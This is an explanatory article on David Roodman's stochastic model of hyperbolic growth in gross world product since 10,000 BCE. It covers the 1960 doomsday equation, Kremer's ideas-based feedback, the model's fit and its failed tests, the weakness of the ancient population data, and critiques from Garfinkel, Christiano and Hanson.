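# David Roodman's "Modeling the Human Trajectory" and hyperbolic economic growth

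## Hyperbolic growth and the feedback that could produce it

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) is a study of how fast the world economy has grown since 10,000 BCE and what that implies for the coming century. Roodman wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He fitted an equation with built-in randomness to estimates of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. In the fitted equation, GWP goes to infinity, with 2047 as the median year. Roodman took this as a sign that the human economy is unstable, not as a literal forecast.

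Roodman's series for gross world product (GWP) starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which is 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 a year, and ends at about $74 trillion in 2019 (both in inflation-adjusted 1990 dollars). The most recent doubling took 19 years, while the earliest ones probably took millennia.

Roodman sets out the mathematics in a technical companion paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), which he posted to the research repository arXiv only in May 2026, with the subtitle "An outside view". The phrase goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An inside view is a forecast built on the details of the case in hand, while an outside view starts from the record of similar cases. On the inside view, population growth will slow or stop by 2100 and poor countries will have less and less catching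 up to do, so world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less. Roodman compared that expectation with twelve thousand years of history. He claimed only that the conflict between the two views might be informative, not that the historical record should prevail.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays the same. At 3% a year an economy doubles about every 23 years, whether it is the size of Iceland's or the world's. In hyperbolic growth, which Roodman calls superexponential, the growth rate itself rises with size:

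growth rate of y = s·y^B

Here y is the size of the economy, s is a constant, and B is the scale effect, which sets how strongly growth responds to size. If B is zero, y^B equals 1 and the growth rate is always s, so growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster. Roodman's preferred estimate of B for GWP is 0.55, which means each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%.

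The equation has an exact solution:

y = (sB(tc − t))^(−1/B)

The date tc depends on s, B and the starting size. As the time t approaches tc, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and because the exponent is negative, y goes to infinity.

Infinitely many doublings of y fit into a finite time because each is shorter than the last by the same proportion. Rearranging the solution shows that the time left before tc is proportional to y^(−B). So when y doubles, the time left shrinks to 2^(−0.55), or about 68%, of what it was, and each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 68, then 47, 32, 22 and so on. The endless sequence adds up to about 315 years, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1.

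Exponential growth makes a straight line on a graph whose vertical axis is logarithmic (equal steps for $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion). Hyperbolic growth makes a straight line when the time axis is also logarithmic and counts down to the end date, tc. Roodman drew GWP both ways. A straight line fits the data badly on the first graph. On the second, with 2047 as the end date, the points lie so close to the line that the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations. Extended forward, the line passes $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. A close fit on such axes is fairly weak evidence by itself, since both scales make large errors look small and the end date came from a fit to the same data.

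### The doomsday equation of 1960

The hyperbolic curve predates Roodman's work, and its first famous use was to model human population. *Doomsday* (1960), by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The usual models of the day, in which growth slowed as a population became crowded and its members competed, worked well for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that creatures able to communicate might behave differently because they can form coalitions. Eventually the whole population is in effect playing a single game against nature, and a larger coalition may play it better. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population size. Their estimate is equivalent to a B of about 1.01 in Roodman's notation.

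That put the date of infinite population at 2026.87, plus or minus five and a half years, and the paper's title named an exact day, Friday, 13 November 2026. The decimal falls in mid-November, but the margin of error is too wide to justify naming a day. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of day was a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

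The date has now passed. UN projections, as given in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), put the world at 8.30 billion people on 1 July 2026 and growing by 0.83% a year, down from a peak of 2.1% in 1968. On the 1960 curve, each doubling takes roughly half the time left until doomsday. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the implied doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The formula did well for three decades, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to falter only around 1993. The gap then grew quickly. The formula gives a population of 8.3 billion in 2004, some 22 years too early.

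Cohen argues that von Foerster went wrong by not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper. On its last page, von Foerster and colleagues called for a "peoplo-stat", a social control on fertility, and estimated that holding population level would require roughly halving the birth rate. The global birth rate has since fallen by about that much without any such control. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the whole paper as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that such growth could not continue. The subtitle of von Foerster's paper does say that population goes to infinity only *if* it grows as it has for two millennia.

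The hyperbola may also describe only part of this history. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted human population from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found very slow exponential growth at first, then gradual acceleration, and a true hyperbola only from about 1700. That hyperbola has its singularity in 2030, close to the date predicted in 1960.

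### From more people to more ideas

Von Foerster's idea of coalitions was suggestive but didn't amount to a mechanism. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in 1993, building on a model by the demographer Ronald Lee. For most of history, extra output supported more people and income per person stayed near subsistence, so technology determined how many people the land could feed. More people also meant more inventors. The economist Simon Kuznets had pointed out in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries benefit everybody. Population growth therefore sped up technical progress, which in turn made the population grow faster. In the simplest version, where the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, B is exactly 1.

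Kremer then tested the idea by regression, which Roodman describes as unique in the earlier literature. He collected population figures reaching back a million years, the earliest of them highly conjectural, and asked how well the population at each date predicted the growth rate up to the next. With data to 1960, just before the worldwide fall in fertility, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. This does not contradict Roodman's 0.55, because the two numbers describe different things, population in one case and output in the other. Roodman switched to output because he thinks it a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate, and because in the last century or so rising output has gone into higher living standards more than into larger families. (The economist Robin Hanson had modelled world output over a similar stretch in 2000, but as a series of separate exponential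 modes.)

The mechanism works because any number of people can use an idea at once. Many farmers can use the same plough design, for example, even though only one can use a particular plough at a time. Economists call goods that can be shared this way non-rival. Roodman quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote of sharing ideas that someone who lights a taper at his "receives light without darkening me".

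Output should therefore rise more than in proportion to inputs when technology is counted as one of them. Suppose the world doubles its workers, factories and skills, with no new ideas. That amounts to building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. Now suppose the world also doubles its technology, so that it gets twice as much from the same workers, factories and skills. Output doubles again, to four times its original level.

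Roodman illustrates this feedback with an economy that starts with 1 unit each of labour, capital, human capital (skills and education) and technology, and produces 1 unit of output. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to add 1 unit to each input, bringing each to 2. Output quadruples to 2 × 2 = 4, with one factor of two from the ordinary inputs and one from technology. In the next generation there is four times as much output to reinvest, so each input gains 4 units and reaches 6. Output grows ninefold to 6 × 6 = 36. After one more generation, each input reaches 42 and output reaches 1,764, a 49-fold rise.

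If technology stays at 1 in the same exercise, output goes 1, 2, 4, 8, doubling every generation. This is ordinary exponential growth. The earlier sequence differs only because output feeds back into ideas.

Neither sequence reaches infinity, because the example moves in steps a generation long, and a finite number of these steps gives only very large numbers. The infinity appears when the steps become infinitely short, so that each discovery spreads and takes effect at once. Real inventions take time to spread, which is one reason Roodman reads the infinity as a sign of the direction of growth rather than a literal prediction.

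### Why the standard model grows steadily

Economists have known about this feedback for decades, but the growth model they teach first, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, does not explode. It has the same inputs as Roodman's example, and the economy reinvests part of its output in capital and, in the version Roodman sketches, in skills. But labour and technology are exogenous, meaning that they grow at fixed rates the modeller chooses, regardless of output.

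Fixing the growth rates of labour and technology is enough to stabilise the whole system. If capital grows faster than labour and technology, each extra machine adds less output, because there are too few workers and ideas to go with it. Reinvestment then adds less new capital in proportion to the existing stock, and capital growth slows until it keeps pace with the other inputs. The economy settles into a steady state, with a constant growth rate that follows from the constant rates the modeller assumed.

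Solow left technology unexplained because nobody had a good account of it, and steady growth matched what industrial countries had experienced for about a century. He also disliked the alternative, remarking that it was one thing for a quantity to pass any bound eventually and quite another for it to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". But his model oddly assumes that a society can become a hundred times richer without any effect on how fast it discovers things. From the 1980s on, Paul Romer and others rebuilt the theory so that spending on research drives technology. This makes technology endogenous, meaning that it is an input that grows because output goes back into it.

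Roodman asked what happens when *every* input is endogenous. Output in his model is the product of the inputs, each raised to a fixed power (economists call this the Cobb-Douglas form). Each input gains from reinvested output and loses a constant fraction to depreciation. Write y for the list of inputs and g for the list of their growth rates, and the system is

g = s·y^B + δ

This is the hyperbolic equation again, with one line per input. The list s holds the reinvestment rates and δ the depreciation rates, which are negative. B is now a table of exponents, recording how strongly the level of each input affects the growth of each of the others and of itself. The equation for how growth rates change over time is

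dg/dt = (g − δ) × (Bg)

with the multiplication done separately for each input. Steady growth requires the left side to be zero. The term g − δ is the part of growth that comes from reinvestment, and it is above zero for every input that receives any. So Bg has to be zero. Unless the exponents in the table happen to cancel exactly, the only way to get that is for every growth rate in g to be zero. Steady, positive growth is therefore impossible in general.

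Stagnation, the remaining possibility, is also unstable under parameter values that Roodman considers reasonable, because a small push up or down builds on itself. He ran two simulations of a Stone Age economy with plenty of people (1 unit) and very little of anything else. With 0.03117 units of each other input, the economy stagnates for thousands of years and then grows explosively around 1800, but with 0.03107 it never takes off and instead decays. Stagnation remains unstable even if each discovery makes the next one harder, unless this effect is much stronger than Roodman infers from American research data.

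In these models, the textbook result of stable, positive growth depends on the modeller treating technology and labour as exogenous. But this is a conclusion about the equations, which assume that the exponents in the production formula never change, that people always reinvest the same shares of output, and that every input responds to output. The last assumption is the weakest today, because richer societies now have fewer children.

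American output per person has grown steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year, as Solow's model would predict but the hyperbolic equation would not. The steadiness still needs an explanation, however. The economist Charles Jones has proposed population growth as its most plausible ultimate source. Roodman replies that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person stayed about the same. Without a better theory of why growth should be constant, he finds it hard to rule out that the steady period is a century-scale departure from the accelerating trend, or the start of a lasting slowdown.

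## Roodman's random growth model and its results

In the equations so far, the starting size of the economy determines everything that follows. History has been less orderly, with shocks such as the fall of Rome, the Black Death and the world wars. Roodman wanted a model in which each shock affects all later growth.

In a hyperbolic economy, a shock to output also changes later growth. With B at 0.55, a plague that cuts output by 10% also cuts the growth rate by about 6% of its value, so the economy falls further and further behind the path it would have taken. Good luck compounds in the same way, so the possible histories spread out widely, and a few of them take off very early. The simplest way to handle shocks is to draw a smooth curve through the data and treat the gaps as errors, but this ignores the compounding because it assumes that a bad century has no effect on the next one.

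Kremer's regression avoided part of this problem by predicting the growth in each period from the population at its start. But it used the same form of equation for periods of every length. If five-year growth follows Kremer's equation, ten-year growth must follow a more complicated one, because the shock in the first five years changes the growth rate in the next five. This matters a lot for Roodman's data, where the first two observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two are only nine years apart.

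Roodman solved this problem with a method used in finance. In the mid-20th century, the mathematician Kiyosi Itô worked out how to do calculus with quantities that fluctuate at random, and economists later used his method to price stock options. In a model built this way, shocks arrive continuously, in infinitely small steps, so a single equation can describe growth over a decade or a millennium.

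### The equation and how Roodman fitted it

Roodman's equation for GWP, written Y, is

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

Here dY is the change in GWP over a very short time dt. The term sY^(1+B) produces hyperbolic growth, since dividing it by Y gives a growth rate of sY^B. The term δY adds a constant percentage change, normally a small loss from depreciation. In the random term, dW is a step in a random walk, as likely to go up as down, and σ sets the size of the steps. Because of the square root, the typical shock in a year is σY^(B/2) as a fraction of GWP, so shocks are larger in a larger economy even as a percentage of output.

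Roodman chose this form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable, and he acknowledges that it may misstate how random economic history has been. To solve it, he defines a new variable, X = Y^(−B). When Y is large, X is small, and when Y reaches infinity, X reaches zero. Itô's rules then give

dX = (bX + c)dt + √(2aX) dW

with a = σ²B²/2, b = −Bδ and c = −Bs + σ²B(B+1)/2. The mathematician William Feller solved this equation in 1951, and the economists John Cox, Jonathan Ingersoll and Stephen Ross made it a standard tool of finance in 1985. Without the random term and the very small b, X would fall by the same amount every year until it hit zero. With the random term, X wobbles on the way down, and the date of the explosion becomes a matter of probability. Roodman tried one version in which X stays at zero once it gets there and another in which it bounces back. The first, in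 which GWP really does explode, fitted the data better.

Feller's solution gives the whole probability distribution of X at any later date, starting from its value today. So for any choice of s, B, δ and σ, Roodman could calculate how probable each GWP figure was, given the one before it. The method of maximum likelihood then picks the four values that make the recorded series as a whole most probable. (Roodman gave the most ancient figures about a third of the weight of modern ones, because they are so uncertain.)

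To compare this method with Kremer's, Roodman simulated 10,000 artificial histories with a known B of 0.552, sampled each one at 36 dates spaced like the real ones, and estimated B with both methods. Kremer's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136 and were slightly too high on average. The new method's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 and almost no bias. But the artificial histories came from Roodman's own equation, so, as he points out, theory guarantees that his method would do better. The test measures how much precision the method gains if the equation is right, but provides no evidence that it is.

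### Four sets of estimates

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series. Two start in 1 million BCE and two in 10,000 BCE. In each pair, one version uses every year after 1950 and the other uses only every tenth year, plus 2019. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data | B | Median explosion year, starting from 2019 | Chance of never exploding, starting from the first observation |
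|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) | 98% |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) | 61% |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) | 15% |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) | about 1 in 6 billion |

In all four, B is many standard errors above zero, and a formal test rejects purely exponential growth. This is the firmest result in the table, but it depends on the ancient data and on the assumption that one equation with fixed parameters covers the whole period.

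Roodman mildly prefers the last row. Its sample excludes the period before language, when ideas may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who had them. It also avoids the tendency in annual data for an unusually good year to be followed by a weaker one. These reversals all come at recent, high levels of GWP, so they pull down the estimate of B. That is a sensible reason to thin the data, but thinning also discards much of the evidence that growth since 1950 has been steady. It makes the predicted explosion 19 years earlier in one pair of samples and 26 years earlier in the other, far more than the standard error of eight years would suggest.

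The million-year fits make humanity's takeoff look very unlikely. In the first row, the chance that humanity never takes off is 98%, and only one of 99 simulated histories takes off. One possible explanation is that people can only look back on a history in which civilisation arose, however unlikely that was. The other is that the model leaves out something substantial, which Roodman says it surely does.

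The preferred fit behaves much more like real history. Roodman calls each simulated history a rollout. One of the 20 rollouts in his blog post explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have not done so by 5000 CE. In a larger set of 10,000, actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles. (It helps that Roodman had fitted the model to this same series.)

Starting from GWP in 2019, the preferred fit gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that the economy never explodes. The chance is so small because X is already close to zero and the shocks are too small to keep it from eventually getting there. This figure assumes that the form of the model is right. Any reasonable estimate of the chance that it's wrong is far larger than 1 in 10^69, so the figure shouldn't be treated as a real-world probability.

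Under some simplifying assumptions, Roodman also converts B into a measure of whether each advance in technology makes the next one easier (above zero) or harder (below zero). He gets 0.20, with a standard error of 0.18, so there is no clear trend either way over twelve thousand years. The same measure for the United States from 1930 to 2015 is about −3. Roodman suggests that ideas may have become harder to find only recently, but that would mean a parameter the model holds fixed has changed.

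### Where 2047 comes from

Readers can reproduce the date with a pocket calculator. The arithmetic here and in the comparison with recent growth below uses Roodman's estimates but does not come from his paper.

GWP in 2019 was $73,640 billion, and 73,640^0.552 is about 486. Multiplying by s (1.47 × 10^−4) gives a growth rate of 7.1% a year. Depreciation is too small to matter. In Roodman's series, GWP grew by 2.9% in 2019, so the fitted curve starts out growing more than twice as fast as the actual economy.

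X was 1/486, or 0.00206, in 2019. Without randomness, it would fall by Bs, or 0.000081, each year and reach zero in about 25 years. Randomness slows the average fall to 0.000072 a year, because a downward shock to GWP raises X by more than an equal upward shock lowers it. At that rate, X reaches zero in about 28.5 years, in 2047 or 2048. Roodman's median, which comes from the full probability distribution, is almost the same.

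The date therefore depends heavily on that 7.1%. In the version without randomness, the time left is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. Keeping B at 0.552 but starting from the actual growth rate of 2.9% gives about 62 years, which puts the explosion in 2081. So someone who fully accepts Roodman's scale effect could still reasonably put the date more than 30 years later.

### Growth since 2019

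On the path that ends in 2047, GWP reaches about $113 trillion in 2025, which is 53% more than in 2019. Actual world output grew by about 16% over the same period, based on the annual growth rates in the International Monetary Fund's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026). It shrank by 3.0% in 2020, then grew by 6.5%, 3.4%, 2.8%, 2.9% and 2.9% from 2021 to 2025.

These figures convert currencies at market exchange rates. Roodman's series adjusts for what money buys in each country, which gives more weight to poorer, faster-growing economies and raises measured growth by about half a percentage point a year. For 2026, the IMF expected growth of 2.6% at market rates, while its headline forecast, which makes the adjustment, is 3.1%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Adding half a point to every year since 2019 raises total growth to about 20%,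 for a GWP of about $88 trillion. On the model's path, growth in 2026 would be above 8%.

This shortfall is only mildly unusual by the model's own standards. A GWP of $88 trillion is about one standard deviation below the model's central path, near the 18th percentile. The range is this wide because the typical yearly shock, σY^(B/2), is 10% of GWP for an economy the size of 2019's. Under the model, a year of −3% growth is therefore as ordinary as a year of 17% growth. In Roodman's series, annual growth stayed between −1% and 7.5% from 1950 to 2019. Because the model allows such large swings, six years of slow growth are only weak evidence against it, which is more a weakness of the model than a strength. Restarting the calculation from $88 trillion in 2025 moves the explosion only to about 2051.

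### Where the model fits badly

Roodman also tested the model against a longer record, which is more informative. For each date from 1600 on, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many paths forward, and recorded the percentile at which actual GWP fell among them. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, with no relation between one and the next.

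GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions, and 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though by then the fit included some of the industrial revolution's growth. From 1960 the percentiles fall, and the last four, from 1990 on, are all low. Growth was faster than the model predicts in the 19th century and has been slower and steadier in recent decades.

In the technical paper, the preferred fit passes one of two formal tests. Its percentiles are spread evenly enough to pass the first (p = 0.49), although Roodman warns that 35 observations may be too few to expose a problem. It fails the second, a test for independence. If the shocks were independent, a correlation this strong between one result and the next would occur less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). The fits with annual data fail both tests.

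The failed test matters because the model fundamentally assumes that shocks are independent. When a surprise in one period makes a similar surprise likely in the next, the equation leaves out some lasting influence, and the standard errors are probably too small. The failed test also makes the shortfall since 2019 more significant than it looks on its own, because the shortfall extends a run of low results that began around 1960. Roodman concludes that the model captures the long-run tendency of growth to speed up but isn't flexible enough for changes as large and sudden as the industrial revolution.

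### What the infinity means

Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the explosion merely possible, but in the preferred fit it is practically certain. He therefore looked for a way to interpret the infinity without output becoming infinite, and borrowed one from Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who argued in 2001 that singularities are idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". A model breaks down in this way when it is applied to conditions where something it leaves out begins to matter. Roodman names three things that his model leaves out.

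One of the model's simplifications is that it ignores the delay before inventions spread. This may be good enough when growth is 1% a year, but perhaps not when it is 1% an hour. Such delays rule out infinite output but not an enormous increase in output, and Roodman considers artificial intelligence the most plausible cause of one.

The model also fixes the shares of output that are reinvested, rather than letting people choose them. This assumption does little harm when an economy is settling into a steady state. It is much worse when the economy is about to become a thousand times larger, because people would foresee some of that growth and behave differently.

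The third is nature. Energy from the sun and the earth's interior limits what an economy can produce, as the economists Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly have stressed. Adding a fixed stock of natural resources to Roodman's model with several inputs doesn't stop the explosion. He therefore ran a version in which resources renew by 0.1% a year and each unit of output uses up 0.01 units of them. The renewal helps growth for a long time, and the take-off comes about a thousand years sooner. But as output soars, it uses up resources faster than they can renew, and output then collapses to zero.

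The simulation shows that a model can accelerate like the historical record without ever reaching infinity, so the infinity in the simpler model is not a good enough reason to reject every model of accelerating growth. It is not a forecast of collapse, because Roodman picked the depletion rate for illustration and nobody in the simulation conserves anything or looks for a substitute. His production formula also makes output fall to zero when any input runs out.

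### How much weight to give the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky found that adding an outside view makes forecasts more accurate, and Roodman hopes for a similar benefit. The analogy is loose, because a railway planner can look up how hundreds of other railways turned out, while Roodman's 35 observations all come from the history of one world economy.

He has also argued, more boldly, that giving the model even a tiny weight should change a forecast a great deal. The model's distribution of future output has such a fat tail that its expected value, the probability-weighted average of all outcomes, is infinite. Mixing any amount of it into a conventional forecast makes the combined forecast's expected value infinite too.

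The mathematics is correct, but the infinite average comes entirely from the paths that reach infinity, which Roodman regards as unrealistic. Suppose a forecaster puts 99% of the weight on steady growth of 2.5% a year, which would make GWP in 2060 about 2.75 times its 2019 level, and 1% on Roodman's model. Suppose also that output has a physical ceiling, which nearly all the model's paths would have hit by then. If the ceiling is ten times the 2019 level, the expected value of the mixture is about 2.8 times the 2019 level, hardly different from the conventional forecast. If the ceiling is a thousand times the 2019 level, the expected value is about 12.7 times that level. The result depends almost entirely on the ceiling, and the GWP series contains no information about where that ceiling is.

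A more modest version of the argument holds. With that 1% weight, the chance of a tenfold rise in GWP by 2060 goes from almost zero to nearly 1%, as long as the ceiling allows it. This difference matters to anyone preparing for extreme outcomes. But the 1% weight is the forecaster's own judgement of how far to trust the model, and it can't be calculated from the model itself.

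## The historical data and the case for separate jumps in growth

Roodman fitted his preferred model to GWP at 36 dates. At most of those dates, nobody measured output or even population. Economists and historians estimated the early figures much later, sometimes from almost no evidence. The claim that growth sped up smoothly over twelve thousand years can be no more reliable than those estimates.

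### How Roodman built the series

GWP is population multiplied by income per person. For population, Roodman took the figures for 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and those for 1500 to 2010 from the economic historian Angus Maddison. (The versions that start a million years ago add three earlier figures from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey.)

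Maddison also supplied most of the incomes, but before 1500 he had estimates only for the years 1 and 1000. For 10,000 BCE Roodman assumed $400 a year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. He filled in the dates in between by assuming that income moved in step with population. This assumption can mislead, as it may have for the period between 1300 and 1400, when average income in the series falls from $551 to $541 because population fell, although historians think the Black Death left surviving Europeans better off.

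| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person (1990 $) | GWP (billion 1990 $) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 (assumed) | 1.6 |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78.4 |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 |

Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, population rises 42-fold, while income per person rises by only 17%. Changes in ancient GWP therefore reflect population almost entirely, and any error in the population estimates carries over directly to the GWP estimates.

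The economist Bradford De Long published a GWP series covering a million years in 1998, but he inferred ancient incomes differently. He estimated them from population growth, using a relationship observed from the early 19th century until about the Second World War, when an extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. Roodman doubts that this relationship holds so far back, because it comes from a period when much of the world was escaping subsistence. Maddison later estimated that income per person fell from $467 to $453 between the years 1 and 1000, whereas De Long's method has it rising from $404 to $494.

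### Roodman's checks, and an error they would miss

To allow for bad data, Roodman borrowed margins of error from a population database that climate modellers use. They run from ±1% for 2000 to ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. He gave each figure a weight of 1/(1 + 2h²), where h is the margin as a fraction, so the oldest figures get a weight of one-third and a figure for 1 CE gets slightly less than half the weight of a modern one.

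Roodman then shifted the whole series down and up by its uncertainty. The downward shift cuts the earliest value to 37% of its original and barely changes the modern ones. It lowers the scale effect, B, from 0.55 to 0.49 and moves the median explosion date from 2047 to 2050. The upward shift raises B to 0.62 and moves the date to 2043.

Switching to De Long's series made more difference. That series stops in 2000, so Roodman cut his own off there too to compare them fairly. His data then gave a B of 0.60 and a projected explosion in 2031, while De Long's gave 0.52 and 2022. Including the 19 years of data up to 2019 in Roodman's series delayed its projected explosion by 16 years.

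B stays well above zero in all these checks. But each check shifts every ancient figure in the same direction, by an amount that shrinks steadily towards the present, so it tilts the curve without changing its basic shape. The checks would not detect an error confined to one date.

The apparent acceleration in population growth after 1 CE depends on the population estimate for that year. In Roodman's series, population grew by an average of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, and by 0.064% a year from then until 1500. If the population in 1 CE was 252 million instead of 168 million, which is well within the ±75% margin, the two rates become 0.041% and 0.037%, and the acceleration disappears. Even with the original figures, the acceleration depends on very slow growth before 5000 BCE. From 5000 BCE to 1 CE, population grew by 0.070% a year, slightly faster than in the fifteen centuries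 that followed.

### The guesses behind the population figures

Roodman warns that published estimates of world population are not independent, because authors have copied, adjusted and extended one another's figures. The estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if they were independent.

The economist Timothy Guinnane (2023) is harsher in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*. He considers many of the numbers in McEvedy and Jones little more than guesses, and the statistical results that rest on them unreliable. McEvedy and Jones were open about the quality of their work, writing that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." Guinnane's working paper of the same title (2021) describes how they arrived at some of the figures. For Burma, they cite a count of houses in 1783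 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet give populations back to 400 BCE. They assigned the same growth between the years 1 and 1000 to 35% of all countries.

For dates before 1500, they often estimated a place's population from the kind of economy they thought it had, so using their populations to measure economic growth is partly circular. They also believed that population had grown exponentially, and defended their figure for 1 CE on the grounds that it fitted an exponential curve. Whether growth accelerated before 1500 depends on that figure, so the atlas isn't independent evidence about the shape of the curve. It can't refute the hyperbolic account either, because an assumption of exponential growth would tend to hide acceleration rather than create it.

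Recent studies still disagree about that shape. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) describes the slow early phase in Yakovenko's account as roughly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, with population multiplying by about 2.7 every 2,800 years. Had that rate continued, the world would have only about 200 million people today. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) instead describes faster-than-exponential growth in the early Neolithic, when land and food were plentiful, followed by slower exponential growth.

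### Garfinkel's critique

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) found very little evidence for long-run hyperbolic growth. He wrote most of it before Roodman's study appeared, and it mainly criticizes Kremer. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Roodman used the same atlas as Kremer for this period, which covers seven of Roodman's 36 dates.

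Garfinkel accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution. He thinks that a one-off transition from a slow-growing economy to a fast-growing one explains this at least as well as a trend going back to the first farmers. When he fitted a version of Kremer's equation to population up to 1700, his range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes both zero, which means exponential growth, and values close to Roodman's 0.55, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

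Roodman replied that Garfinkel had used the wrong test. Garfinkel defined hyperbolic growth as a growth rate roughly proportional to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1. But in Roodman's equation, output reaches infinity in a finite time for any B above zero. Evidence against a B of 1 may therefore weaken Kremer's model without contradicting Roodman's estimate. Garfinkel called the criticism completely valid and said that his document had mixed the two definitions.

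He had also looked at archaeological evidence that is independent of McEvedy and Jones. Larger populations leave more remains, so archaeologists use the number of radiocarbon-dated finds from each period as a rough guide to its population. In several regions the counts show a burst of growth, which the researchers who compiled them usually link to the start of intensive farming there. Roodman called this his favourite part of the critique, because it suggests that farming brought distinct accelerations in different places, as industry did later.

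The AI researcher Paul Christiano found this evidence less convincing. When people change how they live, they also change what they leave behind, so the number of finds can rise even if the population doesn't. He had fitted curves to histories simulated with random, continuously accelerating models, and had found similar-looking bursts. Garfinkel himself thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for deciding between the two accounts. He expected his analysis to be replaced by a more rigorous one that Alex Lintz was then working on.

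Garfinkel's sympathy for the idea of a one-off transition is based largely on the work of historians rather than on growth data. The industrial revolution began in Britain. China was similarly advanced and had something like 30 times as many people, but historians typically credit it with very little technical progress in the same period. If larger populations produce more inventions, China should have progressed faster than Britain. Growth rates also differ enormously between countries for reasons unrelated to population size. South Korea's economy, for example, may have grown ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history. Garfinkel suggests that similar barriers, such as bad institutions or a reliance on plants and animals for energy, may once have held back growth across the whole world.

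In Garfinkel's summary, the economic historian Robert Allen explains how such a barrier might have given way. Expanding trade made English wages unusually high, while coal was unusually cheap. It therefore paid to invent machines that burned coal and saved labour, which would not have paid where workers were cheap. More people could also read and work with numbers, because so many had jobs in manufacturing and trade. Together, these conditions led to the new machines and to organised research, and growth became self-sustaining.

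Roodman answered that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, since they affect how much a society produces from given inputs. A larger population can also try out more such arrangements. Christiano added that a long list of causes is a poor argument for a sudden change, because growth should change gradually unless something makes them all shift together. Garfinkel replied that they did shift within the same few centuries, and that one change may have triggered the next. Neither reply explains why the change happened in Britain and not in China, although a model with randomness, like Roodman's, allows luck a large role.

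### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson had put the idea of separate jumps into mathematical form two decades earlier. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of world output as the sum of three exponential curves, one each for hunting, farming and industry. Hanson updated De Long's series with newer population estimates for prehistory. Roodman found an arithmetic error in one of these estimates, which gave 0.5 million people when the stated area and density imply 9.65 million.

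An economy's growth rate can rise even when each sector grows exponentially, at a constant rate. Suppose an old sector produces $1,000 and grows by 0.1% a year, while a new one produces $1 and grows by 3%. Total growth is 0.1% at first, because the new sector is small. It reaches 0.15% after a century, 0.8% after two and 2.5% after three, then levels off just below 3%. Someone who saw only the middle of this history might well mistake it for hyperbolic growth.

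Christiano objected that a model with three exponentials needs three growth rates and three starting levels, before any allowance for randomness, whereas Roodman's model has four parameters in all. A model with more parameters should fit better, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Christiano also thought that three exponentials fitted the period after 1500 terribly.

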